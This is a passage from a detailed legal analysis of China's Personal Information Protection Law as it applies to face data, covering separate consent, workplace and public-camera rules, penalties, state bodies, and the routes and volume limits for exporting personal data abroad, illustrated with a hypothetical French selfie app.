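Article 29 requires a person's separate consent to process their sensitive data, and written consent where another law or administrative regulation requires it. The PIPL does not define separate consent. A draft regulation of November 2021 would have required consent to each item of data individually, according to Paulger and Dorwart. The final version, which the State Council issued in 2024, defines separate consent as specific and clear consent to a specific act of processing.

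Under the 2025 standard, a company should not combine consent to the use of sensitive data with consent to the use of ordinary data, and it should ask for consent separately for each purpose. An app that uses faces for both login and payment therefore needs two consents.

The PIPL also requires separate consent for several things a company might do with data after collecting it. Suppose a Shanghai beauty salon records a customer's face for its entry gate, prints the portrait in an advertisement, gives it to a cosmetics brand and sends it to a parent company in France. If the salon relies on consent for all four actions, it has to ask the customer for each one separately.

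For the French company's face login, an invalid and a valid way of asking might look like this:

| | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| When the app asks | At first launch, before the user has chosen any function | When the user selects face login |
| What the user sees | A link to a long privacy policy that mentions faces near the end | A separate page about the face template, its purpose, risks and storage period |
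| How the user agrees | The app has already ticked the box | The user taps "I agree to the use of my face for login" |
| What else it covers | Skin research, advertising and sharing with partners | Nothing |
| What happens on refusal | The app closes | The user sets a password |
| How the user withdraws | By writing to customer service in France | With a switch in the settings, which also deletes the template |

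The left-hand column is realistic. In September 2026 Chinese regulators named 82 apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat) for breaking various data rules. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Flags 82 Apps Including Financial and Healthcare Platforms for Illegal Data* (2026), 20 had failed to show a clear privacy notice before first use or had relied on pre-ticked boxes.

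### Does a company need separate consent if it has another legal basis?

A factory that wants to record its workers' attendance by facial recognition may argue that it needs to do so to manage its staff, which is a legal basis under Article 13. Lawyers disagree about whether the factory must also obtain each worker's separate consent.

Article 29 seems to require separate consent for processing sensitive data even when the processing has a legal basis other than consent, since it mentions no exception. The drafting history supports this reading. Duan and colleagues point out that the second draft limited the requirement to processing "on the basis of personal consent", and that the legislature removed those words from the final text. Wang also treats a specific purpose and separate consent as the rule for all sensitive data.

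On the opposing reading, Article 29 requires separate consent only when consent is the company's legal basis for processing the data. This reading relies on the last paragraph of Article 13. In the Supreme People's Procuratorate's English text, a company must obtain consent if other provisions of the law require it, "except under the circumstances specified in Subparagraphs (2) to (7)". Article 29 is one of those other provisions, and the subparagraphs list the six legal bases other than consent. Duan and colleagues prefer this reading, partly because the Chinese definition of sensitive data is so broad. They add that other articles requiring consent also omit the words "on the basis of personal consent", so the omission from Article 29 need not be significant.

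The second reading also produces more sensible results. Medical data are sensitive, so the first reading would require a hospital to obtain an unconscious patient's consent before using their records, although Article 13 expressly allows processing in an emergency to save a life. The deletion from the draft still counts against the second reading, but the legislature may have thought the words unnecessary because Article 13 already contained the exception.

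Later rules also support the second reading. Article 22 of the State Council's regulation requires separate consent for biometric data, but only in a list of duties for companies that rely on consent. Article 6 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2025 measures likewise requires separate consent "where facial information is processed based on individual consent". This condition would be pointless if every use of face data needed consent. Linklaters describes the law the same way in its June 2026 guide.

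A court could adopt the stricter reading despite these rules, because a regulation or departmental measure cannot change a statute. But regulators are unlikely to punish a company for following the wording of their own measures.

The staff-management basis is of limited use to the factory. Duan and colleagues explain that an employer can use it only within labour rules it has adopted through the consultation procedure in the Employment Contract Law. The face scan must also be necessary, and an ordinary attendance system could use badges instead. The employer would have a stronger case for scanning faces at the door to a store of dangerous chemicals, where the use of a borrowed badge could cause deaths. Even there, it would have to inform the workers, protect the data and assess the risks.

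Workers can withdraw their consent if the employer relies on it as the basis for the scan, but if the employer relies on necessity, they can only dispute that the scan is necessary. But a worker who fears for their job may not feel free to refuse consent in the first place. Paulger and Dorwart report that Chinese lawyers and scholars widely regard consent as inadequate where one side has much more power.

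### Children under 14

All personal data about children under 14 are sensitive, so a child's photo is sensitive even if the company does not use face recognition. Article 31 requires the company to get consent from a parent or guardian and to write special rules for handling children's data.

Paulger and Dorwart read the law as requiring parental consent even if the company had no reason to suspect that a user was under 14. Selfie apps are popular with children, so this could be a serious risk for their operators. An app could ask for a date of birth, but children can lie about it. It could also estimate the user's age from their face, but that would mean processing a child's face before getting a parent's consent. Article 31 does not explain how a company should check the child's age or the parent's identity.

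Companies that process minors' data must also audit that processing every year and report the results to the authorities by the end of January, according to Linklaters.

### Cameras in public places

Article 26 keeps the rule from both drafts that cameras and recognition equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and clearly signposted. The operator may use the images and identity data for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. The article covers ordinary images as well as face templates, so it matters little here whether a photograph counts as biometric data.

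A shopping centre could therefore install cameras to deter thieves if it can show that security requires them, but it could not use the footage to recognise its best customers without their consent. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) links Article 26 to a case published in September 2026, in which a property company in Chongqing used cameras to identify customers for marketing.

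Article 26 does not define "public place" or "public security". It is therefore unclear whether an office building's lobby, which is privately owned but open to visitors, counts as a public place, or how much danger would justify recognition equipment there.

### Impact assessments and penalties

Before a company starts to process sensitive data, it has to carry out an impact assessment under Article 55. The duty also applies to automated decisions, to hiring a contractor to process data, and to passing data to others, publishing them or sending them abroad. Under Article 56, the company must examine:

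- whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary;
- how the processing affects people's rights, and what security risks it creates;
- whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and appropriate to the risk.

For face login, a useful assessment would compare the face template with a password or a code sent to the user's phone, consider storing the template only on the phone, and estimate what a thief could do with a stolen template. The company must keep the report for at least three years, but neither article requires it to publish the report or send it to a regulator, so a poor assessment may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

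The penalties in Article 66 depend on how serious the violation is:

| | Ordinary violation | Grave violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the company | Up to 1 million yuan, if it refuses to correct the violation | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue |
| Fine for those directly responsible | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Other measures | Confiscation of illegal income; suspension or closure of the app | Confiscation of illegal income; suspension of business; loss of licences; temporary bans on managers |

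Only authorities at provincial level or above can impose the penalties for grave violations. Article 66 does not define "grave" or specify whether revenue means revenue in China or worldwide. A foreign company with small sales in China could face a much higher maximum fine if worldwide revenue counts.

Under this article, a company can avoid a fine for an ordinary violation by correcting it when told to. An operator might therefore be tempted to collect faces first and ask for proper consent only after a regulator complains. But the regulator can also suspend the app, which may cost more than a fine of 1 million yuan. The CAC has fined companies for misusing faces, mostly in recent years.

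### State bodies

The PIPL also applies to state bodies, including the police. Articles 33 to 37 adapt the rules for them and for other organisations legally authorised to manage public affairs. A state body does not need consent for processing that its legal duties require. But it must keep to the powers and procedures set by statutes and administrative regulations, and it may not process more data than those duties require. On paper, a police department therefore cannot justify a face database with an internal order alone.

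A state body must normally tell people that it is processing their data, but Article 35 makes an exception where notice would impede its work. In those cases, Article 45 also removes people's right to see and copy the data. This makes an unlawful face search hard to challenge, because the person may never learn of it.

State bodies must store personal data in mainland China and carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad. They can also obtain data from companies. Linklaters notes that duties to disclose information generally override the data protection rules, and that the police, prosecutors and courts can demand data for legal proceedings. So the police could obtain a face template that a customer gave to a payment app.

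The case for these rules is that police could not investigate a kidnapping if they had to ask the suspect's permission to search for their face. The law also binds the state to the principle of necessity, which gives officials and courts a standard for judging surveillance projects. The case against the rules is that the state largely supervises itself, since the Ministry of Public Security both runs the police and helps enforce the rules on faces. If a state body breaks the law, Article 68 provides for a correction order from a higher body or a data regulator and disciplinary action against the officials responsible, but no fine.

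## Sending data abroad, 2021 to 2023: the duties and the first two routes

Even if the French skin app processes selfies lawfully in China, it may not have the right to send them to Paris. An export needs a legal basis, like any other processing, and under Article 38 of the PIPL it also needs a permitted route. The three main routes are a security assessment by the CAC, a standard contract with the foreign recipient, and certification by an accredited body. None was ready when the law took effect in November 2021. The CAC issued the rules for the security assessment in July 2022, then announced certification as a voluntary scheme, and issued the rules for the standard contract in February 2023.

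### What counts as an export

A company exports data when it copies them from China to a server abroad. It also exports data that stay on a Chinese server if someone abroad can search, retrieve or download them. So if the French company keeps its selfies in Shanghai but lets an engineer in Paris open them, it needs an export route. Read literally, the CAC's filing guide for the standard contract applies as soon as the engineer has access, even if he never looks at a picture. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as abroad, according to Baker McKenzie's *International Data Transfer*.

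At first it was less clear whether a foreign app exports data when a user's phone in China sends a selfie straight to a server in Paris. Duan, Cai and colleagues noted that the CAC's first guide to the security assessment, from August 2022, did not directly address this case, though it left room for the CAC to add other kinds of export. The second edition of the standard contract guide, from March 2024, does address it, treating any processing abroad as an export if it falls under the PIPL because it serves or analyses people in China. A 2025 draft guide on car data from China's Ministry of Transport, *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）*, uses the same definition.

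This is a practical problem for a foreign company with no Chinese subsidiary. The standard contract is between an exporter and a foreign recipient, but here the French company receives the selfie directly from the user. The guide also calls for a copy of the exporter's Chinese registration certificate, which such a company does not have, and does not explain what to file instead.

A face template that stays on the user's phone does not count as exported, as long as nobody abroad can retrieve it. An app that recognises faces on the phone can therefore avoid the export rules for the template.

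### Duties on every route

Article 38 of the PIPL allows a company to send data abroad only if it truly needs to for business or similar reasons. The company must also take the measures necessary to ensure that the recipient protects the data to the PIPL's standard. This duty concerns what the particular recipient does with the data, so choosing a country with strong privacy law is not enough to meet it.

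Under Article 39, the exporter must tell people:

- the recipient's name and contact details;
- why and how the recipient will use the data, and which kinds of data it will receive;
- how they can exercise their rights against the recipient.

A privacy policy that refers only to "our partners around the world" would fail on the first point. Article 39 also requires separate consent to the export. It contains no explicit exception for companies that rely on another legal basis, so it is unclear whether they need separate consent too, as it is under Article 29 for sensitive data.

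Under Article 40, operators of critical information infrastructure (systems such as power grids and payment networks) must store the personal data they collect in mainland China within the mainland. The same rule applies to companies that process more personal data than a limit set by the CAC. Both groups may send this data abroad only after a security assessment, unless another rule exempts them.

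If a French prosecutor investigating a fraud orders the company to hand over selfies stored in Shanghai, Article 41 forbids the company to comply without approval from the Chinese authorities. The authorities handle such requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. The company may then have to choose between disobeying the prosecutor and breaking Chinese law. The ban covers only data stored in the mainland, not a copy the company has already sent to Paris.

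The CAC can also blacklist foreign organisations under Article 42 if they endanger national security or the public interest. Article 43 lets China respond to countries that discriminate against it in data protection. Creemers and Webster first translated the permitted measures as "retaliatory" and later corrected this to "reciprocal". The article does not list the measures, so companies can hardly plan for them.

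### Why the original limits caught so many companies

The first rules divided exporters mainly by the number of people whose data they held or had sent abroad:

| Situation | Route under the 2022 and 2023 rules |
|---|---|
| Export of "important data", whose leak or misuse may harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health | Security assessment |
| Any export of personal data by an operator of critical information infrastructure | Security assessment |
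| Any export by a company that processes the data of at least 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Exports covering at least 100,000 people since 1 January of the previous year | Security assessment |
| Exports of sensitive data covering at least 10,000 people since 1 January of the previous year | Security assessment |
| Any smaller export of personal data | Standard contract or certification |

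The limit of 1 million people, less than 0.1 per cent of China's population, included everyone whose data a company processed, not just the people whose data it exported. A retailer with a million members in China therefore needed an assessment before it could send its headquarters the phone number of one shop manager.

The limits for exported data were cumulative, and the counting period could last almost two years. If the French company began in January to send the face templates of 500 new users to Paris each month, its total would reach 10,000 people in August of the following year, when the app would still be very small by Chinese standards.

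The rules also had no minimum, so a firm with 30 employees in Suzhou that kept its staff list on a server in Lyon had to sign and file a standard contract or get certified. WilmerHale complained in *China Publishes Draft Rules to Ease Data Export Compliance Burden* (2023) that this cast "a very wide net" over multinationals. The rules for the standard contract expressly forbid companies from splitting one large export into several small ones to avoid an assessment. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed most of the limits and exempted many routine exports, but it kept the 10,000-person threshold for sensitive data.

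### The security assessment

The assessment begins with the company's own review of the risks. DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), a translation of the rules in force since September 2022, lists what the company must examine:

- whether the export and the recipient's use of the data are lawful and necessary;
- how many people and what kinds of data the export covers, and how sensitive the data are;
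- whether the recipient has the staff and technology to protect the data;
- the risk of a leak or misuse, and whether people can still enforce their rights;
- whether the contract with the recipient covers all the necessary duties.

The company must complete this review within the three months before it applies. According to Duan and colleagues, the CAC's first report template also required details of the company's shareholders, its data centres and the bandwidth of the lines that would carry the data. The applicant had to describe any penalties or investigations from the previous two years. It delivered everything on paper, with a digital copy on a compact disc.

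The provincial CAC office has five working days to check that the file is complete. The national CAC then has seven working days to decide whether to accept it and 45 to finish the assessment. These stages add up to at most 57 working days, or between 11 and 12 weeks, but the CAC can extend the last one if the case is complicated or documents are missing. The rules do not limit the extension.

The CAC's review covers much the same points as the company's own, but gives more weight to national security and the public interest. The CAC also examines the data protection law and cybersecurity environment of the recipient's country, so it can approve an export to one country and refuse the same export to another. The rules still apply to every destination, and Hu Xiao, who heads the CAC's data bureau, wrote in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *China's head of top data security regulator*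 that they do not target any particular country.

A company that disagrees with the result has 15 working days to ask the CAC to reconsider, and the second decision is final. An approval lasted two years under the 2022 measures, and the CAC has since extended that to three. The company needs a new assessment sooner if certain facts change and the change affects the data's security. For example, the French company might have to apply again if it obtained approval to export selfies to Paris for rating skin and then wanted to use them to train face recognition software.

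### The standard contract

The standard contract leaves most of the checking to the companies. The CAC's *Measures for the Standard Contract for the Export of Personal Information* (2023), in force since June 2023, require them to use the CAC's text, though they may add terms that do not conflict with it. The exporter must first carry out an impact assessment, which must cover how the recipient country's law would affect the contract. It can start sending data as soon as the contract takes effect, which may be weeks before an official reads it. Within ten working days of that date, it must file the contract and the assessment with the provincial CAC office, which has 15 working days to check them.

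The text binds the foreign recipient to a large part of Chinese data protection law. Among other things, the recipient must:

- use the data only for the purposes listed in an annex, and keep them for the shortest time necessary;
- delete the data afterwards, including all backups;
- tell the exporter immediately about a leak, or about a request for the data from its own government;
- pass the data to another company outside China only if there is a real business need, the people concerned know about it, and the new recipient accepts equivalent duties in writing;
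- let the exporter audit its work, answer the Chinese regulator's questions and comply with its decisions.

If local law forbids the recipient from keeping one of these promises, either company can end the contract, and the recipient must return or delete the data.

The person in the picture can enforce much of the contract as a third-party beneficiary, without signing it. The exporter has to explain this to them, and they acquire the rights unless they refuse within 30 days. They can ask for a copy of the contract and ask either company to show, correct or delete their data. If that fails, they can complain to the regulator or sue in a Chinese court.

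If either company breaks the contract and infringes the person's rights, it is liable to that person. Where the law makes the two companies jointly liable, the person can claim from either or both. This helps a user in Chengdu, who may find it hard to enforce a judgment in France, because the exporter usually has assets in China. The exporter also has to prove that it performed its duties under the contract. But users can enforce these rights only if they know about the contract, and few are likely to ask for a copy before something goes wrong.

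The contract is also relevant to the dispute over consent, because it requires the exporter to get separate consent only where the export is "based on individual consent", a condition that Article 39 does not contain.

### The queue

Companies that were already exporting data had until the end of February 2023 to comply with the assessment rules. By a week before the deadline, the CAC's Beijing office had advised more than 310 organisations and received 48 formal applications. By then the CAC had approved two Beijing applicants, Air China and Beijing Friendship Hospital, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The hospital wanted to share data with a medical centre in Amsterdam for a research project.

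The queue of applications grew over the summer. In PaRR's *China's stringent data export assessments leave MNCs in limbo, say lawyers*, one lawyer estimated that companies had filed about 3,000 applications with provincial offices by August 2023, and two others put the number of approvals at 40 to 50. Most applicants were still exchanging drafts with those offices, and some had withdrawn and refiled four or five times. The estimate of 3,000 may be too high or include repeated filings. Even in Beijing, only 117 organisations had applied by January 2024, according to Zhenye Wang and a co-author.

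Many companies received only partial approval. A multinational might be allowed to send staff records to headquarters, but without the employees' identity card numbers, bank accounts or social security details. One lawyer estimated that companies that had to keep data in China faced costs of between a few million and several hundred million yuan. Anonymising the data was hardly an alternative, because the PIPL treats data as anonymous only if nobody can reverse the process.

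Published approval rates differ widely. China Economic Review's *China yet to approve around 75% of data export applications*, a summary of a Financial Times report, put approvals at about a quarter of all applications. Hu's figures suggest a much higher rate. By 8 May 2024 the CAC had completed 234 assessments and refused 26 exports, about 11 per cent. Both figures can be right, because Hu counted only the cases that provincial offices had passed on to the national CAC, and counted partial approvals as approvals. For a company planning an export in 2023, the lower figure was probably the better guide, since it could not send data while its application was stuck in a provincial office.

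The CAC eased the rules in March 2024 and a year later had completed only 298 assessments in total, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025).

Companies had filed just over 760 standard contracts by May 2024. Until two months earlier, almost every firm that sent any personal data abroad without needing an assessment had to file one. The low total suggests that many firms had probably not done so. China has since fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026).

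Missing consent was a common reason for refusal. In 2023 lawyers told PaRR that the CAC had turned down applications without proper records of separate consent, which companies could rarely produce for data they had collected years earlier. Chik reports in *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers* that a CAC official gave the same explanation for most of the failures in 2024. A company with a large archive of old selfies would have the same difficulty if it had relied on consent, since it would need to contact each user again.

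### The hotel guest

In a September 2023 judgment, published in August 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court considered when sending personal data abroad requires separate consent. Morgan Lewis' *Chinese Court Concluded Landmark Case on Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information* (2024) sets out the facts. A Chinese customer had bought membership cards of an international hotel group through its Chinese affiliate. He booked a hotel in Myanmar on the group's app, gave his name, nationality, phone number, email address and bank card number, and clicked to accept the privacy policy. The policy allowed the group to send his data to recipients in more than 100 countries and regions.

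He sued the group and its affiliate. The group is registered in France and hosted its website outside China, but the PIPL applied because the group collected data from people in China, as Hunton's *The First Case in China on Personal Information Protection* explains. The defendants argued that they needed the transfers to perform the booking contract and that the customer had in any case agreed to the policy.

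The court accepted that the hotel needed all the types of data he had provided. It then separated the transfers by recipient and purpose, as Mayer Brown (2024) describes:

| Recipient | Purpose | Necessary for the booking? | Separate consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel in Myanmar | Providing the room | Yes | Not needed |
| A company in France that ran the central reservation system | Handling the booking | Yes | Not needed |
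| Other companies abroad | Marketing | No | Needed, but missing |

The click on the privacy policy did not count as separate consent. The policy ran to nearly 20,000 words, covered many purposes, and did not make clear who would receive the data or how they would use it. The court held that a company must first give a separate, more prominent notice about the export and then obtain consent to what that notice describes.

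The defendants also argued that the customer should have complained to them before suing. The court disagreed, because he was relying on his basic rights to know about and decide on the use of his data. A person has to ask the company first only when enforcing rights such as access or correction. The court ordered the defendants to apologise in writing, pay him 20,000 yuan and delete his data, including the copies held by the recipients.

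The judgment supports the view that separate consent is needed only where a company has no other legal basis. It probably applies to sensitive data too, because the booking included a bank card number and the PIPL lists financial accounts as sensitive. Other courts do not have to follow it, but it is consistent with the wording of the CAC's standard contract.

By this reasoning, if the French company runs its skin software in Paris, it could probably send a selfie there without separate consent, because the user has asked for a rating. A stricter court might ask whether the software could run in China or on the phone instead. If the company also sent the selfie to a cosmetics brand in Milan for advertising, it would need separate consent even under the Guangzhou court's approach.

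## Sending data abroad, 2024 to 2026: relief for most data, little for faces

The CAC's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024), issued and effective on 22 March 2024, raised or dropped most of the limits that had caused its backlog of applications. They exempt many small or routine exports from all three routes (the security assessment, the standard contract and certification) and override the 2022 and 2023 rules where they conflict. Some guides still repeat the old limits, which could lead a company to apply for an assessment it does not need.

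The rules were relaxed much less for sensitive data. In *数据跨境流动新规正式生效*, the law firm Han Kun (2024) considered the sharper line between sensitive and ordinary data the biggest change from the CAC's September 2023 draft. The limits on exporting face templates are almost the same as before.

### The limits now in force

The table shows which route a company needs if it does not run critical infrastructure and no purpose-based exemption applies. "Ordinary" means personal data that are not sensitive.

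| Data exported | Rules of 2022 and 2023 | Since 22 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, fewer than 100,000 people | Contract or certification | None |
| Ordinary data, 100,000 to 999,999 people | Security assessment | Contract or certification |
| Ordinary data, 1 million people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Sensitive data, fewer than 10,000 people | Contract or certification | Contract or certification |
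| Sensitive data, 10,000 people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Important data, any amount | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Under the CAC's 2022 assessment measures, a company holding the data of 1 million people needed an assessment for any export. The Provisions dropped that rule, so a retailer with a million members can now send its overseas headquarters a shop manager's phone number without filing anything. The Provisions also shortened the counting period, which now begins on 1 January of the current year instead of the previous year. For sensitive data, these were the only changes to the limits.

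The exemption for small volumes covers data on fewer than 100,000 people, "not including sensitive personal information". Article 8 requires a contract or certification for sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people. It sets no minimum, so exporting even one face template triggers the requirement.

The unofficial English translation by Hao (2024), *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, can mislead readers. It exempts data on "not more than 100,000 persons", but the Chinese text means fewer than 100,000. In Article 10 it refers to "individual consent", but the Chinese term means separate consent.

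Operators of critical infrastructure cannot use the small-volume exemption. They still need an assessment to export any amount of personal data, unless the exemption for contracts, staff management or emergencies applies. Under the Provisions, a company need not apply for an assessment on the ground that its data are important unless the authorities have told it that they are or have published a description that covers them.

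The CAC completed nearly 12 assessments a month up to early May 2024, but only about six a month between then and March 2025. The looser limits are the most likely reason, though delays in provincial offices may also have contributed. The totals do not show how many of the exports involved face data.

### Exemptions that can cover a face

Three other exemptions in Article 5 apply to ordinary and sensitive data alike and have no upper limit on the number of people. All three require that the company truly needs to send the data abroad.

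The broadest exemption covers data needed to make or perform a contract with the person concerned. Article 5's examples include cross-border shopping and payments, opening an account abroad, booking flights and hotels, and applying for visas. For example, a customer in Shenzhen might open an account with a bank in Singapore that compares her selfie with her passport. The bank's Chinese partner could probably send the selfie to Singapore without a standard contract or a certificate, even if it did the same for 50,000 other customers.

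Skin ratings are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so the French company could again argue that the user has asked for a rating. In most of the examples, however, the customer has chosen something foreign, such as a hotel or a visa. The rating software could just as well run in China, which weakens the argument.

The Guangzhou Internet Court's hotel judgment gives the company some support, since the court accepted that the transfer to the reservation system in France was necessary. But the guest had booked a room abroad, and the court was ruling on separate consent, not export routes. The necessity argument fails for face login, because users could log in with a password instead.

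The second exemption covers staff data that a company needs to send abroad under lawfully adopted labour rules and a lawfully signed collective contract. If an engineer from Shanghai often works in a secure laboratory in Lyon, for example, the company may need to send her face template there so that she can open the door. The company would find it much harder to justify sending the templates of all its Shanghai staff, most of whom will never visit.

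The third covers emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or property. For example, a Chinese tour operator could send a foreign hospital a photograph to help identify an unconscious traveller.

Article 4 also exempts data that only pass through China. A Korean company can send its Korean users' selfies to a contractor in Chengdu for labelling and get them back without using any of the three routes, provided the contractor adds no personal or important data from China.

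A company that qualifies for one of these exemptions must still, under Article 10, inform people, obtain separate consent and carry out an impact assessment, as statutes and administrative regulations require. The legal scholar Liu Jinrui argues in *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善* (2024) that an exemption lifts only the prior checks that protect individuals' rights. On that view, the boundary between personal data and important data matters a great deal, because Article 5 does not exempt important data. A large collection of faces could lose its exemption if the authorities classed it as important.

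### Three worked counts

Suppose the French company now has a subsidiary in Shanghai, which can sign a standard contract with its parent company in Paris. The subsidiary computes a face template for each user who turns on face login and sends a copy to Paris. Each month, 500 more users turn on face login.

By the end of the first year, the subsidiary has exported the face templates of 6,000 people. This is below 10,000, so it needs a standard contract or certification but no assessment. It needed one of the two before it sent the first template in January, since small volumes of sensitive data are not exempt. If it sends only new users' templates in the second year, the count restarts at zero and reaches 6,000 again. The old rules would have counted the two years together, and the subsidiary would have reached the assessment limit in August of the second year.

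If Paris also does the matching, the app sends a new template to France each time a user logs in, so the first year's users count again in the second year. If all 6,000 return and another 500 join each month, the total reaches the 10,000 limit in August and 12,000 in December. The company would have reached the limit in the same month under the old rules, so the shorter counting period doesn't help it.

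To export templates of 12,000 faces, the company needs an assessment rather than a standard contract or a certificate. It should allow several months for this and apply in the spring to have approval by August. It could avoid the assessment by matching faces in Shanghai or on the phone itself and exporting no templates.

Repeated logins by one person within a year should not raise the total. Beijing's *Negative List for Data Export* (2025), a list of restricted exports for the city's free-trade zone, counts each person once. It also excludes exports covered by the exemptions for contracts, staff and emergencies. So if the company had 9,990 face-login users and also sent 30 employees' templates to Lyon under the staff exemption, the count would stay at 9,990.

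In another year, the subsidiary exports the names and phone numbers of 90,000 customers, along with the face templates of 50 people who tested a new version of the app. The templates need a contract or certification, although the customer records alone would not need any transfer route.

The Provisions count the two kinds of data separately, so the contract appears to be necessary only for the templates, and the 90,000 records remain exempt. For the same reason, 99,980 ordinary records and 50 templates would not cross the limit for ordinary data. But the company must still either sign the CAC's contract for the 50 templates and file it with the provincial office, or pay for certification. It would be simpler to test the app in Shanghai and send only the error rates to Paris.

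All three results assume that the data are sensitive, which is clear for templates but less so for photographs. If a selfie used only to rate skin is ordinary data, the company can export selfies of fewer than 100,000 people a year without using any route. If the selfie is sensitive, perhaps because the rating reveals a skin disease, the company needs a contract to export even one person's selfie, and an assessment once the total reaches 10,000 people in a year.

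### Certification

Companies at first had little detail on how to use certification to export data. The CAC and the market regulator issued full rules on 14 October 2025, after publishing a draft that January, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Clarifies Requirements on Personal Information Protection Certification* (2025). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules (2025) defines certification as confirmation by an accredited body that a company's data exports and related processing comply with the law and the relevant standards.

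Certification has the same upper limits as the standard contract. *China Releases Certification Measures for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (Zhou, 2025) lists certification as open only to companies that do not run critical infrastructure or export important data, and that since 1 January have exported either ordinary data on 100,000 to 1 million people or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000. A company may not split its exports to stay below the limits. A company exporting the face data of 12,000 people therefore cannot avoid the security assessment by getting certified.

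The company must complete the usual notice, separate consent and impact assessment before it applies for the certificate, as China Daily's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025) reports. The certificate lasts three years, and a company that wants to renew it must apply six months before it expires. GB/T 46068-2025, a national standard with more detailed requirements, took effect on 1 March 2026.

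The two routes differ mainly in who checks the company and what they check:

| | Standard contract | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provincial CAC office, after the company files | An accredited body, before it issues the certificate |
| What they check | One export and the contract behind it | The company's management, technology and safeguards |
| Later supervision | Mainly by the exporter itself | Continuing checks by the body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate |
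| Fee | None for filing | The body charges a fee |

Zhou, a consultant, recommends the contract for occasional, low-risk exports and certification for companies that export data often or want to show customers good data protection. The rules let any eligible company choose either. For a company sending 50 faces once, the contract is almost certainly cheaper.

Certification may be more useful to a foreign company with no Chinese subsidiary, which cannot easily use the standard contract. A foreign processor can apply for certification through a representative or a designated organisation in China. The French company could have used this route before it opened its Shanghai office, as long as it exported the templates of fewer than 10,000 people a year.

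Only bodies officially qualified to certify personal information protection may issue the certificates. The regulators had not yet published a list of these bodies when Zhou wrote, soon after the rules came out. Zhou expected the market regulator and the CAC to choose them jointly.

### Free-trade zones

Article 6 of the Provisions lets China's free-trade zones draw up "negative lists" of the data that still need an assessment, a contract or certification before export. A company in a zone can export data not on that zone's list without any of the three, but it still has to meet the other duties, such as informing people.

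A provincial committee must approve each zone's list, and the zone must then file it with the CAC and the national data administration. Shanghai's 2024 list also needed approval from the national body that coordinates data security, according to the Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's questions and answers on the list.

Beijing's 2025 list covers nine sectors, from cars to banking, and several of its entries concern faces or other biometric data:

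| Sector and use | Data | Contract or certification | Security assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car companies, footage from outside the car | Faces not yet processed as national rules require | Not available | Any amount |
| Car companies, all uses | Biometric features, images and other sensitive data | Fewer than 10,000 people | 10,000 or more |
| Self-driving companies, model training and remote diagnosis | Enrolled faces, voiceprints and fingerprints; video from inside and outside the car | 10,000 to 49,999 | 50,000 or more |
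| AI companies, model training, algorithm development and product tests | Images that contain sensitive data | 10,000 to 49,999 | 50,000 or more |
| Makers of drugs and medical devices | Biometric data on particular groups, fields or regions | Not available | 10,000 or more |
| Airlines, customer service | Sensitive data of any kind | Fewer than 100,000 | 100,000 or more |

The first row is stricter than the general rule for faces. Car cameras film people who cannot refuse, and the list treats the footage as important data if the company has not processed the faces as required. The company then needs an assessment even if the footage shows only one passer-by. Beijing's 2024 list already contained this entry.

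The rows for self-driving and AI companies offer relief by raising the assessment limit from 10,000 to 50,000 people. They may also remove the need for a contract below 10,000. The wording supports this fairly clearly for AI companies, because the entry for smaller amounts of sensitive data covers only uses other than training, development and testing. If so, an AI company in the Beijing zone could send a foreign laboratory images of 9,000 people's faces to train a model without a contract or certification. The same company in Chengdu would need one or the other to send an image of even one person's face, if the image counted as sensitive.

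The AI entry, however, does not mention faces, and it relies on the 2020 Specification to decide which labels attached to the images are sensitive. It covers text, speech and images but not video, and it is doubtful whether a face template, which is a list of numbers, counts as an image. Companies must also prepare the images according to separate security requirements for generative AI.

The exemption below 10,000 people is less certain for self-driving companies, because another entry in the list covers "all situations" in which a company exports sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people. That entry excludes people already covered by the special entry for training and diagnosis, but the special entry only starts at 10,000, so the exclusion may not apply to smaller exports. A cautious company would ask the zone's administration before relying on the exemption. The list also classes some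 road footage with clearly recognisable faces as important data, for example if it comes from a fleet of at least 100,000 vehicles.

The French company would fall under retail and modern services, which include consumer apps. If it moved to the Beijing zone, it could export ordinary data, such as names and purchases, on up to 999,999 members without using any route. The list also raises the limits for some sensitive data used to manage memberships, including browsing records and "login verification information". The company could argue that this term covers face-login templates. But the argument is risky, because the corresponding entry for smaller exports mentions only login passwords, and neither entry mentions faces. If the argument fails, the national limits apply to the company's face templates.

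### A draft for the largest companies

In August 2026 the CAC proposed stricter rules for the companies that hold the most data. The CAC's draft *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定* (2026), which combines two earlier drafts, would apply to "large personal information processors". The CAC would consider three things when deciding which companies belong in this group:

- whether the company processes the data of at least 10 million people;
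- whether it provides an important online service involving personal data, or runs several kinds of business that involve such data;
- whether its processing has a major effect on national security, the economy, social stability or public health.

A photo app with 12 million users would therefore not automatically qualify. A company that passed the first test and believed it met the other two would have to report itself through its provincial office. The CAC and other departments would then publish a list of large processors.

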